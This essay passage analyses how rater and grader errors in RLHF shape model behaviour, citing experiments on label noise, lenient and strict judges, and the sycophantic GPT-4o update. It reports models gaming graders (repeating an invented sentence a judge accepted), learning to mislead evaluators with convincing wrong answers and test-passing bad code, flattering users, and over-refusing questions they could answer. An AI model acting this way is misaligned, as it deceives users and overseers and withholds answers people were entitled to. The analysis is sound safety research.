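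The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this. With unlimited data, randomly flipping 15% of the labels halves a score gap of 3, and flipping 23.5% halves a gap of 1. This doesn't change accuracy, which depends only on which score is higher. Gemma's figure is higher than this calculation gives for any gap, perhaps because training made only one pass through the data. If all the gaps shrink by half, developers can undo the effect by halving the drift penalty β.

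Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on unaltered labels. That model's own picks scored 0.335 higher than a random pick, but the picks of the model trained with half the labels reversed scored about the same as a random pick. Yet every reward model, including the one trained with half the labels reversed, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. So a rising reward during training isn't evidence that the outputs are getting better.

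It also mattered which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed a random 30% of the labels, DeBERTa ranked 20% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on unaltered labels, compared with 40% when Wu reversed the 30% with the smallest score gaps. This pattern may not hold for every task, since Li and colleagues found that errors in comparing similar clips often did little harm to simulated robots.

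Accuracy is even less useful for finding a blind spot, because the test labels usually come from the same raters. In the earlier example, 10% of comparisons include an answer with an invented citation. Raters prefer that answer in 60% of those comparisons and choose correctly in 95% of the rest. A reward model that always predicts the raters' majority choice agrees with 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5% of new labels. One that always ranks the better answer first agrees with only 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%, so developers who choose the model with the higher measured accuracy will choose the one with the blind spot.

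### Errors about single answers

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested whether a model applies a grader's mistakes to new questions. In 814 reinforcement-learning runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

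Each run used 750 training questions from one of three datasets and lasted 120 steps, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The graders were:

- an answer key;
- five AI judges of roughly the same size as the trained models, which saw only the question and the answer;
- two better-informed judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a small judge that could see the correct answer;
- the model's own most common answer among 32 samples taken before training;
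- artificial graders whose errors the researchers chose.

Yue and Vance then tested the models on about 750 new questions per dataset. They recalculated the reward using the true answers and counted how often a model said "I don't know" to a question it had answered correctly before training. They treated an answer as correct if it matched the answer key or Sonnet judged it correct. Human annotators agreed with Sonnet's judgment on 93% of the items they could settle.

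A judge that accepts a wrong answer has missed a bad output. On training questions, a judge was 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to accept a wrong answer from a model it had trained. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so only 9% of the effect carried over.

One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of all wrong answers, with no pattern for a model to learn. After models were trained with this grader, it accepted 83–85% of their wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of those to new ones, the rate expected by chance. The models had memorised which wrong answers the grader accepted. This happened mainly when they saw the same question again, and extra training steps without more repeats added little.

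Isolated misses mostly don't spread to other questions, but they can still affect the model's general behaviour. A lenient judge rarely penalises guessing, and Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions when trained with one, compared with 11 when trained with the answer key. The difference arose because the model had never learned to abstain when unsure, not because it had carried over particular wrong answers.

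### Errors about a kind of question

Yue and Vance made the judges stricter to discourage guessing, which exposed a different blind spot. One set of training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the strictest version of the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other former capitals it had known, but for only 1% of present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused, so it still knew most of them.

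To check whether the 12 verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied another judge's rejections, then changed its verdicts on those 12 answers by hand. The table shows how many former capitals the models knew before training but refused to name afterwards, averaged over two runs.

| Rejected training answers about former capitals | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
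| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

They repeated the test on Llama with a more lenient grader, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key. Accepting all 12 answers led to 5% refusals, and rejecting all 12 led to 90%, with three runs for each. Llama said "I don't know" to 8% of ordinary new questions in the first case and 6% in the second, so nobody could tell from its overall refusal rate that a category was missing.

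The models also exaggerated differences in how often their judges rejected correct answers on different topics. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama model trained with that judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

Combining judges didn't help, because they tended to reject the same answers. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers. The resulting models refused to answer for 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals.

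Whether an error spreads seems to depend on whether the model can see what the affected outputs have in common. Yue and Vance compared the size of each effect on new questions with its size on training questions:

| Grader's error | Effect on new questions, as a share of the effect in training |
|---|---|
| Accepts arbitrary wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
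| Accepts wrong answers that every judge accepts | 0.26 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects right answers to a random half of each type of question | 0.04 |
| Rejects most right answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

### Whether missed faults spread in the same way

The judges in the capitals experiment rejected good answers, a mistake called a false flag here. Raters who pass invented citations make the opposite mistake, a miss. A model can respond to false flags on a topic by saying "I don't know", but to exploit a miss it has to produce more of the bad output. The experiment therefore doesn't directly show that a model would produce a fault more often because raters missed it.

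The results for long answers come closest to the case of raters who systematically miss one kind of bad output. The grader in that experiment accepted most wrong answers of five words or more, so the bad outputs it missed shared a visible feature. Long answers spread to new questions in all eight runs. Models also became more likely to answer new questions of the kind where their own judge would accept a wrong answer. In the most extreme case, which occurred in one of three runs, a smaller model trained without a drift penalty answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, because its judge accepted that sentence.

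Yue and Vance also tested directly whether false rejections spread more than false acceptances, and found no clear difference. They conclude that the visible pattern matters, not the direction of the error. They cite two other papers from 2026 in which models learned to exploit wrong answers that AI judges accepted.

I think missed invented citations would probably spread, perhaps as a habit of adding references whether or not the model knows a real one. This is because it's easy to see that a text contains a reference but hard to tell from the text that the reference is false. The evidence for this comes from short factual answers and fairly small models. Yue and Vance didn't train models on open-ended tasks, and in a preliminary check on one such task, the judges' rejections weren't concentrated on particular categories.

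Using the model's own most common answer as the grader avoided most of the damage on former-capital questions. Models trained this way refused only 9–11% of those questions, and on average they earned about as much true reward as models trained with the answer key. But this grader can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. On one dataset, Qwen was often confident and wrong, and after training on its own answers it gave 28 wrong answers per 100 new questions.

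### How training changes the average miss rate

An average miss rate goes out of date when training removes mostly rude outputs, as an earlier example showed. Training can also make invented citations more common, even if nothing spreads to new prompts. Suppose the 1,000 outputs of the running example are possible answers to one prompt, and the reward is the chance that raters don't flag an answer. With β = 0.5, the closed-form solution multiplies the share of each kind by e^(reward/0.5) and rescales the total:

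| True kind | Before training | Reward | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 600 | 0.98 | 820 |
| Rude | 300 | 0.05 | 64 |
| Invented citations | 100 | 0.90 | 116 |
| All bad outputs | 400 | | 180 |
| Average miss rate | 26% | | 60% |

The number of bad outputs falls by more than half, which is an improvement. But invented citations become slightly more common, and a correction that still used the old miss rate would estimate 96 bad outputs instead of 180.

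Suppose training replaces rude outputs with invented citations, so that there are now 100 rude outputs and 300 invented citations. Raters miss 5 of the rude outputs and 270 of the invented citations, so the average miss rate is 275/400, or 69%. The number of flags falls from 307 to 137, and the old correction estimates 163 bad outputs. Developers would think that training had removed well over half of the bad outputs, when there are still 400.

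This second case is plausible if raters compare answers and prefer the ones with invented citations. If they score an invented citation one point above an honest answer, as in the earlier example, training with β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of an invented citation over an honest answer by e², or about 7.

Separate miss rates for each kind of bad output stay accurate longer than an average, because the 5% and 90% rates don't depend on the mix. A rising share of answers with a feature that raters don't check, such as references, is a warning sign that can be measured without true labels.

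### When faulty outputs become more convincing

Even separate rates go out of date if training makes faulty outputs harder to recognise. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models that are now several generations old. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another wrote Python programs.

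For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and one on general chat preferences. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people checked programs in a pilot study.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The middle columns of the table give miss rates on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The last column gives the share of all judgements that were wrong.

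| Task and reward | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Wrong judgements, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training hardly made the models' answers more correct, but their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's program passed 58%, yet only the original model's program failed the evaluators' tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard.

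Changes this large can ruin a correction. The model did little better than guess between two options, so probably about half of its answers were wrong. In that case, m + a is roughly twice the share of wrong judgements. With the general reward model, 1 − m − a falls from about 0.18 to about 0.04, so the correction magnifies random errors in the labels 28 times instead of 5. With the task-specific one, m + a comes to about 1.17 after training, which means the evaluators were more likely to approve a wrong answer than a right one. A correction using the rates from before training would then push the model further in the wrong direction.

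These results may not be typical of RLHF, though. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the questions never received the passage. The model being trained received only the beginning of it, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check its answers, so training could only make them more persuasive.

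Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They used a newer language model that reasoned step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they withheld the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions, and they don't dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people.

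Their criticism weakens the study as evidence about ordinary training but not about blind spots, because a reward model that isn't given the passage is limited in much the same way as a rater who never looks up references. The human evaluators had the passage and still approved far more wrong answers after the model was trained. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

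### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of several changes in the update was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down works like a flag, and users might not give one to an answer that agrees with them.

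OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This suggests that when one source of feedback misses a problem, it does less damage if another source that catches the problem is weighted heavily enough.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the new reward. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy, looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users.

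The episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI says only that the ratings probably amplified it, and its account doesn't compare versions trained with and without them. The episode is also weak evidence about paid raters, who judge answers to other people's questions and have less reason to enjoy being agreed with. Some users may also have noticed the flattery and liked it, unlike raters who fail to notice an invented citation.

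OpenAI's first explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If so, even a careful audit of individual answers might have missed part of the problem, because an answer that seems supportive on its own can do harm when a user gets the same kind every day.
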